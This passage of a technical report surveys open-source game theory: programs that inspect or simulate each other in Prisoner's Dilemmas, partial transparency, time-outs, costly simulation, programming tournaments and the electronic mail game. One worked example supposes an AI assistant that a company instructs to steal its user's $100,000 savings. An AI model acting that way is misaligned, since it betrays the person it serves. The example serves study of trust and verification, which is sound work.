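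The payoffs jump from 0 to 2 because each program turns its belief into a yes-or-no decision. A program could instead cooperate with a probability equal to its total. At t = 0.47, two such DupocBots would each cooperate 72% of the time and earn 1.44. This pair is only an approximate equilibrium, because a player could gain 0.02 by switching to a TitForTatBot that follows the same rule.

### Demanding certainty

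At α = 1, cooperation requires full transparency because of how the researchers built their maps. Below full transparency, every belief gives some probability to every program in the library, including DefectBot, so DupocBot can never be certain that its opponent is one it should cooperate with.

A lower caution permits cooperation but removes DupocBot's guarantee. For example, at α = 0.2 and a behavioural transparency of 0.14, an opponent's OBot produces a total of about 27% in DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates, OBot defects, and DupocBot gets −1 every time they meet. At a caution of 0.5, DupocBot avoids such losses in this library only because none of the eight programs is a well-disguised defector.

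Suppose the library also contained a program that defected against DupocBot, and the map could barely tell the two apart. Even if the map identified every other program exactly, for either of these it would produce a belief split about evenly between the two. A DupocBot with a caution safely below 0.5 would cooperate with both and lose to the defector. One with a caution safely above 0.5 would defect against both, including its own copy.

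With a different map, programs that require certainty can cooperate even at low transparency. Suppose, in an example not taken from the literature, that a map reveals only whether the opponent is one of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. This removes about 0.95 of the 3 bits of uncertainty, for a transparency of 0.32. Two DupocBots with α = 1 then cooperate, because all three programs would cooperate with them. If a player switches to a program outside the group, DupocBot defects. No program in this library can exploit DupocBot, even though DupocBot does not know which of the three programs it faces.

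More information can also support less cooperation, because what a program learns about its opponent's conduct matters more than how many candidates it can exclude. A different library of eight could contain four programs and, for each, a program that always does the opposite. A map that reveals the opponent's pair, but not which of the two programs it is, removes 2 of the 3 bits, for a transparency of 0.67. Yet every player has undetectable deviations, so mutual defection is the only outcome of a pure equilibrium.

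Cooperation can fail even when every deviation is detectable. In the behavioural experiments, each program produces a different belief at any transparency above 0, so no player has an undetectable deviation. Cooperation still fails below the thresholds because the programs' rule requires stronger evidence than the beliefs provide.

### Programs that respond by degrees

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces the library with a continuous range of programs. Each player chooses a number, and each program's chance of cooperating rises smoothly with its player's number plus γ times the opponent's. Slightly increasing a player's number raises the opponent's chance of cooperating γ times as much as the player's own, so γ is the responsiveness to small changes.

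If both programs start near even odds and the players make small adjustments to improve their own payoffs, play provably moves towards cooperation when γ is above a threshold and towards defection when it is below. With the payoffs used throughout this report, the threshold is 1/3. When neural networks had to learn this responsiveness from scratch, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

Todorov and colleagues assume that the programs read each other's numbers exactly and leave noisy reading to future work. A direct calculation suggests that, near the starting point, the threshold would stay at 1/3 if errors of any given size were equally likely to be too high or too low, because such errors weaken both programs' responses in the same proportion.

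Passing this threshold does not guarantee an equilibrium. For example, when γ = 0.5 and players can choose numbers from −5 to 5, two players who both choose 5 almost always cooperate, and each gets a payoff of 2. If one switches to −5, that player cooperates only 8% of the time while the opponent still cooperates 92% of the time, which raises the switching player's payoff to 2.70. The opponent's program responds enough to deter small changes when the chance of cooperation is near 50%, but not enough to deter this large one.

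### Limits of the experiments

The thresholds of Duclaux and colleagues apply only to their library and maps. They count a pair of programs as an equilibrium if no program in the library does better, but a real opponent could write a new one. They tested larger libraries at full transparency. When they added two programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. They ran the partial-transparency experiments only on the original eight programs.

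Two entries in the table of outcomes, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on the open question about the length of consistency proofs. The main results adopt the convention that DupocBot finds no proof within its limit, so it does not cooperate with either program. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation at full transparency. Programs also cooperate fully at high partial transparency, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low transparencies and disappear before the upper range begins. The researchers therefore do not claim a single threshold in that case. They also leave open whether greater transparency always preserves the outcomes that less transparency supports.

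The work is a recent preprint. A proof checker has verified the results for each pairing, including that the two unresolved ones depend on the open question. The main uncertainty is therefore how well eight short programs and two artificial measures of distance represent what real programs could learn about each other.

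## Time limits and the cost of inspection

A program can have its opponent's full source code and still be unable to predict much of what the opponent will do, because the analysis takes time. If the program must stop after a fixed number of steps, it cannot distinguish two opponents that behave alike up to that point and differently afterwards. A time limit therefore makes inspection partial even when the program has access to all the code. DupocBot's limit on proof length has this effect, as does any limit on simulation.

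### Cutting off a simulation

The following calculations are original. Suppose that an ε-grounded FairBot gives up and defects if d runs, counting its own, have started and none has cooperated outright. When it plays a copy of itself, the simulated runs have the same limit but start later, so the real program reaches its limit first. It therefore cooperates with probability

1 − (1−ε)^d.

With ε = 0.1 and d = 20, this is 0.88, and each player earns 1.76 instead of 2. The table shows how often each program cooperates at other values.

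| ε | d = 5 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

The smaller ε is, the more chains of simulations hit the limit. To keep time-outs below 1% of games, ε must be at least about 4.6/d, where d is the limit on runs. This minimum is 0.21 for a limit of 20 runs and 0.05 for a limit of 100. A player with little computing time must therefore use a larger ε, and so loses more to defectors.

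Two FairBots with a cut-off are not quite an equilibrium, because a player can gain by switching to a program that always cooperates. That program answers immediately, so FairBot never times out against it, and the player who switches earns 2. With d = 20, the gain from switching is 0.24 at ε = 0.1 but only 0.0016 at ε = 0.3, which most players could ignore.

Giving one player more computing time hardly helps. Suppose one FairBot has a limit of 20 runs and the other a limit of 1,000, both with ε = 0.1. The 1,000-run program simulates the 20-run program, including its limit, and copies the defections that the limit causes. The 1,000-run program cooperates in 89% of games and the 20-run program in 88%. The player using the 1,000-run program earns 1.74, slightly less than the other player's 1.79.

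### Cooperating when time runs out

FairBot could cooperate on a time-out instead of defecting. Two copies would then always cooperate and earn 2 each, but a program could exploit this by stalling. Suppose the rules allow each program ten seconds. FairBot has to stop simulating after, say, nine seconds to leave time for its own answer. A program that idles for nine and a half seconds and then defects will finish in the real game but never in FairBot's simulation. FairBot therefore cooperates every time, and the stalling program earns 3. The deviation is undetectable because FairBot's simulation times out in the same way whatever the other program would have done next.

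As a compromise, FairBot can choose at random after a time-out. If it cooperates after half of its time-outs, with ε = 0.1 and d = 20, two copies earn 1.88 each and a stalling program earns 1.65. Stalling becomes more profitable than submitting a FairBot once the probability of cooperating after a time-out exceeds about 59%. As with forgiveness, FairBot loses more when it meets a defector, and its average loss to a program that stalls is now 0.55.

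Time-outs can also defeat a program that has judged its opponent correctly. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an inspector that avoids nested simulation by editing the opponent's code. The inspector replaces each step where the opponent would simulate it with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program can still defect. One test case is BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, or defects if the simulation doesn't finish. The edit removes the slow simulation, so the edited BudgetBot always cooperates, and the inspector cooperates too. In the real game, BudgetBot may run out of time while simulating the inspector and defect. If it does, the inspector gets −1 under the running payoffs, although BudgetBot's author never meant to exploit anybody.

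A comment on the post proposes giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, called "gas", from which it can pass a share to any simulation it starts. This ensures that everything halts, but if programs can see how much gas they have, they could identify the real run, where defection goes unpunished, because only that run starts with the full amount.

### When everybody knows the limit

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a setting in which visible limits matter in the same way. Two agents share a device that simulates their whole interaction and shows both the result before they act. The simulated agents have such a device too. Each simulation has a small chance, such as 1%, of not being run, in which case the agents at that level must act without seeing one. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

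The paper proves that this game, like the one between time-step programs with shared randomness, is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game for any number of players. If the refusal probability is 1%, an agent about to act should believe there is only a 1% chance that it is real, no matter how many simulations it has just watched. Defecting benefits the agent only if it is real, and otherwise makes the agents watching it stop cooperating. Both agents can therefore sustain cooperation with grim trigger.

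A hard limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in equilibrium. Suppose the device runs at most three nested simulations and starts each with probability 0.8. Agents who have seen three know they are real, which happens in 51% of games, and they defect. Agents who have seen two then have no reason to cooperate, because anybody watching them will defect anyway. The same reasoning applies to agents who have seen one or none. The game is equivalent to a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, where defection throughout is the only equilibrium outcome.

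Kovarik and colleagues point out that an uncertain limit avoids this. In their example, a person has to pull a lever for each new simulation and will eventually lose patience, but nobody knows when. They add that some games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma allow cooperation even under a fixed limit.

FairBot's private cut-off does not cause the same unravelling. If a program cooperates at once, FairBot always sees this within the limit. That program earns 2, and no program can earn more against a FairBot with ε of at most 2/3.

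How hard it is to build a convincing simulation also depends on what the agents have to see. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each let a trusted third party donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, depending on what the other gives. Each donor submits a program that takes a list of simulated donations and returns a number. The third party can run the whole scheme on one computer, and the programs cannot tell which run is real. If the agents instead paid from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build indistinguishable copies of the banking systems.

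### When simulations multiply

The joint device runs each agent once per level. At a refusal probability of 1%, there are 99 nested simulations on average, so with two agents it makes about 200 runs. Cooper and colleagues' time-step programs do a similar job without a shared device, but they repeat a lot of computation.

Each run simulates every program at every earlier step, so with two players and T earlier steps, one real program sets off 3^T runs, including its own. At ε = 0.05, T is 19 on average, and 3^19 is about 1.2 billion. Each further step is 95% as likely as the one before but triples the work, so the average work over all games is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

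Most of these runs are duplicates. Runs of the same program at the same time step receive the same inputs, so each earlier step needs only one distinct simulation per player. If the program stores each result and reuses it, a technique called memoization, then 19 earlier steps take 39 runs instead of 1.2 billion. Cooper and colleagues prove that with memoization the expected running time is finite and grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, if the programs' policies can process a history in polynomial time.

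Memoization makes a large difference under a hard limit. With 1,000 runs available and ε = 0.05, a two-player program without memoization can handle at most six earlier steps, so it times out in 70% of games. With memoization, it can handle 499 and practically never times out. The plain two-player FairBot does not need memoization because each of its runs starts at most one other run.

### Charging for computing time

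A player may lose some payoff with each computing step instead of having a fixed time limit. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, note that research on program games treats access to the other player's code as free, except for Fortnow (2009), whose model discounts payoffs for computing time. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a more general theory of games with costly computation, in which each player chooses a program and the payoff depends on both the actions and that program's complexity.

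When simulation reduces payoffs, a small ε is a disadvantage. For example, if each simulated run multiplies the player's payoff by 0.99, two FairBots with ε = 0.1 earn 1.83 each on average, while two with ε = 0.01 earn only 1.01, even though they always cooperate.

A player can skip inspection entirely by submitting a program that always cooperates, which earns 2 against a FairBot. But if both players do this, neither program checks the other, and either player could earn 3 by defecting instead. The exact-match program has an advantage here because a copy that skipped the comparison to save time would have a different text, so the other player's program would defect against it.

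### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík and colleagues study this temptation to skip the check in games where one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. The company may have instructed the assistant to cooperate with her or to steal the money. For $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the assistant first, and she then trusts it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The payoffs in thousands of dollars are as follows, with Alice's first:

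| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the assistant, she walks out in every equilibrium. If she can, there is also an equilibrium in which she simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble instructs it to defect 7% of the time. In this equilibrium, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

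Neither player could settle on a fixed choice. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would skip the $7,000 simulation, and if she never checked, Bobble would always cheat. Alice has to check at a rate that leaves Bobble indifferent between 25 for certain and a 1/6 chance of 150. Bobble has to cheat at a rate that makes the simulation worth exactly the $7,000 it costs. That rate is 7%, because Alice loses $100,000 whenever Bobble cheats and she hasn't checked.

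A lower price therefore does not make Alice simulate more often. At $1,000 she would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. This equilibrium holds up to a price of $20,000, where Bobble cheats 20% of the time and Alice gains nothing on average. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulating player's strategy stays constant as the price changes and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes.

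Paid simulation helps when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player cannot trust the other. More precisely, suppose both players would be better off than in any ordinary equilibrium if the second could visibly commit to an action and the first then chose a best reply. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation is cheap enough, there is then an equilibrium that both prefer to every ordinary one. (The theorem excludes games in which ties among the first player's best replies matter to the second.)

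The Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet this condition. In the model, the simulating player always chooses the best reply to what the simulation reveals, and defection is the best reply to either action. The information is therefore useless to the player, who would not give up any of its payoff to get it.

Programs that bind their players to reciprocate can restore the value of inspection. In an example constructed for this report, players choose among a FairBot with ε = 0.1, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each nested run reduces the payoff of the player who started the chain by 0.01. In one equilibrium, 37% of players submit FairBot, 59% always cooperate and 4% always defect, and everybody earns 1.87 on average. A larger reduction per run would raise the share of defectors and leave the share of FairBots unchanged, as in Alice's game. However, the equilibrium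 depends on players having only these three programs to choose from. A program that recognised the unconditional cooperator by its text could defect against it and cooperate with FairBots, and would earn 2.50.

In other games, simulation is useless to one player or harmful to both. In zero-sum games, it can benefit only the player who simulates. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners can start a profitable business, and one of them then chooses a password to protect their joint earnings. If the other could easily simulate that choice, he would steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profit.

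Being able to simulate can even harm the player who has the ability. Consider this game, with the simulating player's payoffs first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and earns 2. If the column player expects the row player to simulate, she can choose Right. His best reply is then Up, which gives him 1 and her 2. Because he observes her choice, she gains the advantage of moving first, like the leader in Bagwell's example. When simulation is free, both outcomes are possible, but if somebody paid the row player to simulate, only the second would remain.

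Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which both players benefit only if the cost of simulation is neither zero nor prohibitive. They assume throughout that the simulation is perfectly accurate and predicts even the other player's random choices.

### Two tournaments

Two contests offer some evidence of what people write when programs can read each other and computing is limited. The forum LessWrong held the first in 2013. Its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran the opponent's code against a specific program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent cooperated in that run. The sample set no time limit of its own, so an opponent that never halted would have kept it from answering.

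*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports on a contest with 21 entries, some of them fairly intricate. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. Oesterheld recalls a winner that simply defected, which conflicts with this report if he meant the same contest.

Random play does badly against programs that test their opponents. With the running payoffs, a program that cooperates 40% of the time earns 0.8 on average against the sample entry, while one that always cooperates earns 2. The result therefore suggests that few entrants wrote programs that reliably rewarded cooperation. It is weak evidence of what experienced players would do, because if the contest were repeated, everybody would have a reason to recognise random programs and defect against them.

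The second contest ran on Manifold, a prediction market site, where people could also bet on the winner. Filan, who took part, recalled that entrants wrote very short JavaScript programs and that the organiser disqualified any program that ran for too long. An entry that simulated its opponent could therefore be disqualified because the opponent was slow. Many entrants instead wrote programs that searched the opponent's text for a string that by itself guaranteed cooperation. Filan thought this strategy did not quite make sense but was better than nothing for people who could not fit a cleverer analysis into the limits.

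Each person could submit up to three programs. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to enter a main program and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against all others, and then bet on the main program. The helpers would have needed almost no computing time, because they only had to recognise a text that their author already knew.

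## Uncertainty about whether the code can be read

Both tournaments guaranteed that every program could read every other. Without that guarantee, a program that can read its opponent may not know whether the opponent can read it, or whether the opponent knows it can be read. In a well-known example from economics, even very small doubts of this kind prevent two players from coordinating at all.

### The electronic mail game

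The example is Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989. Two generals in different places must each decide whether to attack an enemy, which is equally likely to be weak or strong. The payoffs here come from Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*. If the enemy is weak, they are as follows, with general 1's first:

| | General 2 attacks | General 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
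| **General 1 attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **General 1 waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the enemy is strong, a general who attacks gets −2 whatever the other general does, and one who waits gets 0. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 2/3 chance that the enemy is weak and the other general also attacks.

Only general 1 learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, general 1's computer automatically sends a message to general 2's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one gets lost. Each message has a small probability λ of getting lost. When the exchange stops, each general sees how many messages his own computer sent and decides what to do.

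With λ = 0.01, 99 messages arrive on average when the enemy is weak. Yet neither general ever attacks, by the following induction.

1. If general 1's computer sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so he waits.
2. If general 2's computer sent nothing, either the enemy is strong or the first message got lost. The probability that the enemy is strong is 1/(1+λ), or about 99%, so general 2 waits.
3. Suppose general 1's computer sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which has probability λ, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1−λ)λ. The probability that his own message got lost is therefore λ/(λ + (1−λ)λ), which simplifies to 1/(2−λ). This is always more than one half, and with λ = 0.01 it is 0.5025.
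4. If his message got lost, general 2 waits, by step 2. Attacking therefore earns general 1 at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51, so he waits too.
5. General 2 faces the same odds if his computer sent one message and received no reply, and general 1 waits if that message got lost. General 2 therefore also waits. The argument repeats for two messages, three messages and every higher number.

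If the enemy's weakness were *common knowledge*, meaning that both generals knew of it for certain, each knew that the other knew, and so on without end, they could attack together and earn 1 each. The messages produce many layers of this knowledge, but the next layer is always missing. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves the result for any gain from a joint attack and any larger loss from attacking alone.

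### How much shared belief is enough

A guarantee of coordination does require common knowledge. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* presents a 1990 theorem by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, which shows that if a protocol ensures the generals never attack separately, then whenever they attack, the attack must be common knowledge. Unreliable messages cannot create this common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for games in which a failed attack brings an infinite loss. In these games, the generals can gain from attacking only if they can attain common knowledge.

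When failure is only finitely bad, the generals can accept some risk, and a weaker condition than common knowledge may be enough. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed *common p-belief*. A fact is common p-belief if everybody gives it a probability of at least p, everybody gives a probability of at least p to everybody's doing so, and so on at every level. They showed that this can be tested without checking infinitely many levels. A fact is common p-belief exactly when some event occurs that, whenever it occurs, leads everybody to give a probability of at least p to both the event and the fact.

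Suppose the computers send only the first message and no confirmations. When the enemy is weak and the message arrives, general 2 is certain that both are true and general 1 gives this a probability of 99%. The enemy's weakness is then common 0.99-belief, which exceeds the 2/3 that an attack requires. General 1 can attack whenever the enemy is weak, which earns him 0.97 on average in those cases, and general 2 can attack whenever he receives the message.

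With endless confirmations, the enemy's weakness is never common p-belief for any p above (1−λ)/(2−λ), which is 0.4975 when λ = 0.01, because a general whose last message went unanswered assigns only this probability to the other having received it. Extra messages therefore add layers of knowledge but reduce the common belief from 0.99 to below one half. Liang calls the layers of knowledge "almost-common" knowledge and the high common belief common "almost-knowledge". If the loss from attacking alone were less than 0.99 instead of 2, general 1 would attack without a confirmation in step 4, and the induction would stop there.

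Removing the confirmations or informing both generals in the same way can restore coordination. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) introduces a mediator who informs both in the same way, and finds that the generals can coordinate if messages are reliable enough. For example, if the mediator sends each general one message when the enemy is weak, a general who receives his message assigns probability 1 − λ to the other having received one too. With the payoffs above, both can attack on receiving a message if λ is at most 1/3.

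Other changes help less. *Faulty Communication* shows that coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. Coordination may also fail when players choose whether to communicate. *Three is a crowd* (De Jaegher and Rosenkranz, 2009) points out that players may lock each other into requiring many confirmations before they act.

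### Generals who reason only a few steps

Rubinstein himself doubted that people would refuse to attack after a long exchange of messages. Strzalecki explains this intuition by limiting how many steps of reasoning each general can take. A level-0 general always attacks, and a general at any higher level chooses his best reply assuming that his opponent is at a lower level.

If everybody believes that the opponent is exactly one level below, the number of messages a general needs grows with his level, and no number is enough for all levels. This changes if high-level generals give enough weight to opponents well below them. Suppose a general's last message went unanswered, and only opponents at the level just below his would wait if that message were lost. If he gives probability q to that level and attacks, he does so alone with probability q/(2−λ), so he attacks as long as q is below (2−λ)/3,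 or about 66%. Strzalecki proves that under a condition of this kind, there is an equilibrium in which generals at every level attack after some finite number of messages. This remains true if fewer than a third of the generals reason without limit and know how common such generals are.

These results depend on how generals at level 0 behave. If they never attack, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody else does.

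Experiments support the intuition about inexperienced players. Strzalecki describes one that Colin Camerer reported in 2003, in which people played a version of the game with a maximum number of messages. In the early repetitions, everyone who saw six or more messages attacked. With repetition, people demanded more messages before attacking, until they demanded more than the maximum and coordination ended. Experience moved play towards Rubinstein's prediction, whereas in Huck and Müller's experiment it moved play away from Bagwell's.

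*An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2012) tested a theory by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. The theory predicts that players will give more attention to messages if they choose whether to send them or if communication is costly. The results gave little support to this prediction, and some contradicted it.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had 802 people play a game with the same logic but no messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, but otherwise both must go to their offices. A colleague who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the other may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. A colleague who arrives at 8:40 has to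 consider that the other may arrive at 8:50 and face that problem, and so on back to 8:10. They can rule out a mismatch only by always going to their offices.

Most people did not reason this way. More than 80% of pairs met in the canteen when both arrived before 8:50, but almost half ended up in different places when one arrived at 8:50. Fewer than 4% of participants said that no arrival time made the canteen safe, and 89% thought that somebody who arrived at 8:10 had common knowledge that both were in time.

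The 680 participants recruited online each started with $10 and could have kept $9.80 by always choosing the office, but their mistakes left them with $2.36 on average. Meeting in the canteen was worth only about a cent more per round than meeting in the office, while a mismatch could cost up to $9.21, depending on how confident a player claimed to be. Players learned little from repeated rounds. About 90% still chose the canteen at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50.

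### Programs that may be unable to read each other

None of this directly describes programs, because the generals decide after seeing their messages, whereas a program's text fixes its replies in advance. The rest of this section is an original analysis of whether the unravelling can occur in program games. It uses the running payoffs unless stated otherwise.

Suppose each program independently reads the other's text correctly with probability v and otherwise receives nothing. A program's action can depend on whether it has read its opponent, but not on whether its opponent has read it. An exact-match program cooperates if the text it reads is identical to its own, and defects if the text is different or it receives nothing.

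Two such programs each cooperate with probability v and earn 2v, or 1.80 when v = 0.9. A player who switches to a program that always defects earns 0, because the other program defects whether it reads the new text or nothing. No other switch earns more, so the pair is an equilibrium at every v above 0. Its payoff falls in proportion to the rate at which reading fails.

A program that has read its opponent cooperates without needing confirmation that the opponent can read it. If the opponent can't, the program gets −1, which happens to each program in 9% of games when v = 0.9. Its author accepts this because an opponent that can read the program would not cooperate if the instruction to do this were missing. The players don't have to agree about v, as long as both believe it is above 0.

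DupocBot would need a small change, because it can't prove that an opponent will cooperate when that opponent may be unable to read its code. It would have to search for a proof that the opponent cooperates *if* the opponent can read DupocBot's code.

Players can do better if their programs sometimes cooperate when they can't read each other's code. Let h be the probability that a program cooperates in that case. Two such programs each earn 2(v + (1−v)h), and a program that always defects earns 3(1−v)h against one of them. The pair is an equilibrium when h is at most 2v/(1−v), so h can be 1 once v reaches the usual threshold of 1/3. The table shows the highest h at several values of v.

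| v | Payoff if programs defect when they read nothing | Highest h | Payoff at that h | Payoff to a defector at that h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This trust is safe only if players cannot control whether others can read their code. A player who hides a defecting program earns 3 against a program that always cooperates with opponents it cannot read, but 0 against one that defects when it cannot read its opponent.

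### Programs that act on confirmations

Suppose each program is also told, before acting, whether its opponent has read it. If a program has read its opponent but the opponent has not read it, the opponent will defect, so cooperating lowers the program's payoff by 1 and brings no benefit. The programmer would therefore like to add a clause that makes the program defect if its opponent has not read it. Whether this clause raises the program's payoff depends on what opponents check.

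One kind of opponent checks only the situation it is in. It has read the text, so it checks what the program does after learning that its opponent has read it. The clause never applies in that situation, so the program passes. Another kind checks the whole plan, including what the program would do if its opponent had been unable to read it. This kind defects if it finds the clause. Between these is an opponent that runs the program once, tells it "your opponent has read you" with the true probability v, and copies the result. With v = 0.9 and opponents that defect when they read nothing, the payoffs are as follows:

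| What the opponent checks | Payoff without the clause | Payoff with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Only the present situation | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| One situation drawn at random | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| The whole plan | 1.80 | at most 0 |

The clause raises a player's payoff only against the first kind, so unravelling can start only there. If both players add the clause, their programs cooperate only when each has read the other, and they earn 2v², or 1.62. The unravelling stops there because each program has exact information about whether each has read the other.

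Cooperation could break down further if these notices can get lost. Suppose player 2's program sends a notice when it has read player 1's text, the two programs automatically confirm each other's messages, and each message gets lost with probability 0.01. For simplicity, suppose also that player 1's program can always read player 2's. With v = 0.9, if no notice arrives, player 1's program should give only an 8% chance to player 2's program having read its text. This is below 1/3, so player 1's program does better to defect against an opponent that checks only the present situation.

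Player 2's program now faces the generals' problem. If its notice goes unanswered, the probability that the notice arrived is 0.4975. If it did not arrive, player 1's program defects. Cooperating therefore earns at most 3 × 0.4975 − 1, or about 0.49. Since this upper bound is positive, the argument for defecting fails and the unravelling need not continue.

With a benefit of 1.5 instead of 3, the same calculation gives −0.25. Player 2's program then defects until it receives a confirmation, player 1's program has the same reason to wait for the next one, and cooperation disappears no matter how many messages arrive. In general, the unravelling continues if c/b is above (1−λ)/(2−λ), or roughly when the benefit is less than twice the cost. Howard's payoffs, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, narrowly meet this condition, and the calculation gives −0.005.

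Cooperation collapses at low benefits for any programs that respond to a defection only in the situation where it occurs. It is less certain that cooperation survives at a benefit of 3, because the figure of 0.49 assumes that an opponent that received the last message matches the program's action exactly. A real opponent would not know which of two stages the program had reached, and nobody has proved that programs could coordinate under that uncertainty.

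The chain of confirmations makes no difference against opponents that check the whole plan, whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. As with Block and Levine's codes of conduct, a program that defects at any stage loses the opponent's cooperation whenever the opponent reads it. This again requires the programs' replies to be binding.

Checking the whole plan is harder than checking one situation, and players may have little reason to do it. Programs that require an exact match check the whole plan automatically and punish any other text. But if programs test each other's behaviour instead, one that checks only the present situation earns the same 1.80 against opponents without the clause, so such programs can spread. With v = 0.9, however, a program with the clause gains on average only if more than 95% of opponents have stopped checking the whole plan, because it gains 0.09 against those and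 loses at least 1.80 against the rest.

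## Unfamiliar opponents compared with misread opponents

Research on program games often describes programs as robust, in two senses. A program is robust to unfamiliar opponents if it cooperates with equally cooperative programs however they are written. It is robust to misreading if it still cooperates with the same opponent after receiving a wrong letter or a wrong simulated action.

A program can tolerate misreadings without being able to cooperate with unfamiliar opponents, and vice versa. A program that compares source text and allows a few misprints cooperates with a damaged copy of itself but defects against a cooperator written in another programming language. DupocBot cooperates with that opponent if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, but one misprint in the wrong place can make it defect against its own copy.

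### An aim without a definition

Most claims about robustness in this literature concern unfamiliar opponents. In their February 2026 interview, Oesterheld told Filan that this kind of robustness is an intuitive aim rather than a solution concept like Nash equilibrium, although he had used the word in the title of a paper. When he and his co-authors presented their later work on simulation at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they argued for robustness without formalising it.

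An obvious definition would require a program to treat opponents alike if they behave alike. Filan pointed out that this can leave out programs that seem to differ only in wording. For example, one exact-match program might have the rule "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Each cooperates only with its own text, so they behave differently, and the definition doesn't require any program to treat them alike.

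Cooper and colleagues came closer by defining simulation-based programs recursively. Such a program may learn about its opponent only by running it against other simulation-based programs. Without that restriction, a program could run its opponent against an exact-match program, which would reintroduce text comparison.

Game theorists have a formal concept for small mistakes, trembling-hand equilibrium, which Oesterheld mentioned as a contrast. It tests whether a strategy is still a best reply when players occasionally choose the wrong strategy by accident, rather than when they misread each other's programs.

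### Programs of different designs

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld examined robustness to unfamiliar opponents by pairing four programs from different lines of research: the ε-grounded FairBot, DupocBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". He showed that any two of them cooperate and are in equilibrium, provided that ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot tolerates some randomness. The exact-match program is not compatible with any of the four.

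The argument for DupocBot and FairBot uses Löb's theorem. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with DupocBot.

1. If F has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. This follows from DupocBot's text.
2. If DupocBot cooperates with FairBot, then F is true, because FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's action. This follows from FairBot's text.
3. The proof system can therefore prove "if F has a proof, then F is true".
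4. By Löb's theorem, F has a proof. DupocBot finds it and cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 2 also applies to it and is exactly the statement it has to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as two aspects of the same thing, since a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does.

FairBot's random choices complicate these proofs only slightly. Oesterheld treats a random program as a deterministic one that receives a string of random bits. With ε = 1/8, for example, FairBot cooperates outright if the first three bits are 0. A proof then has to cover only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't.

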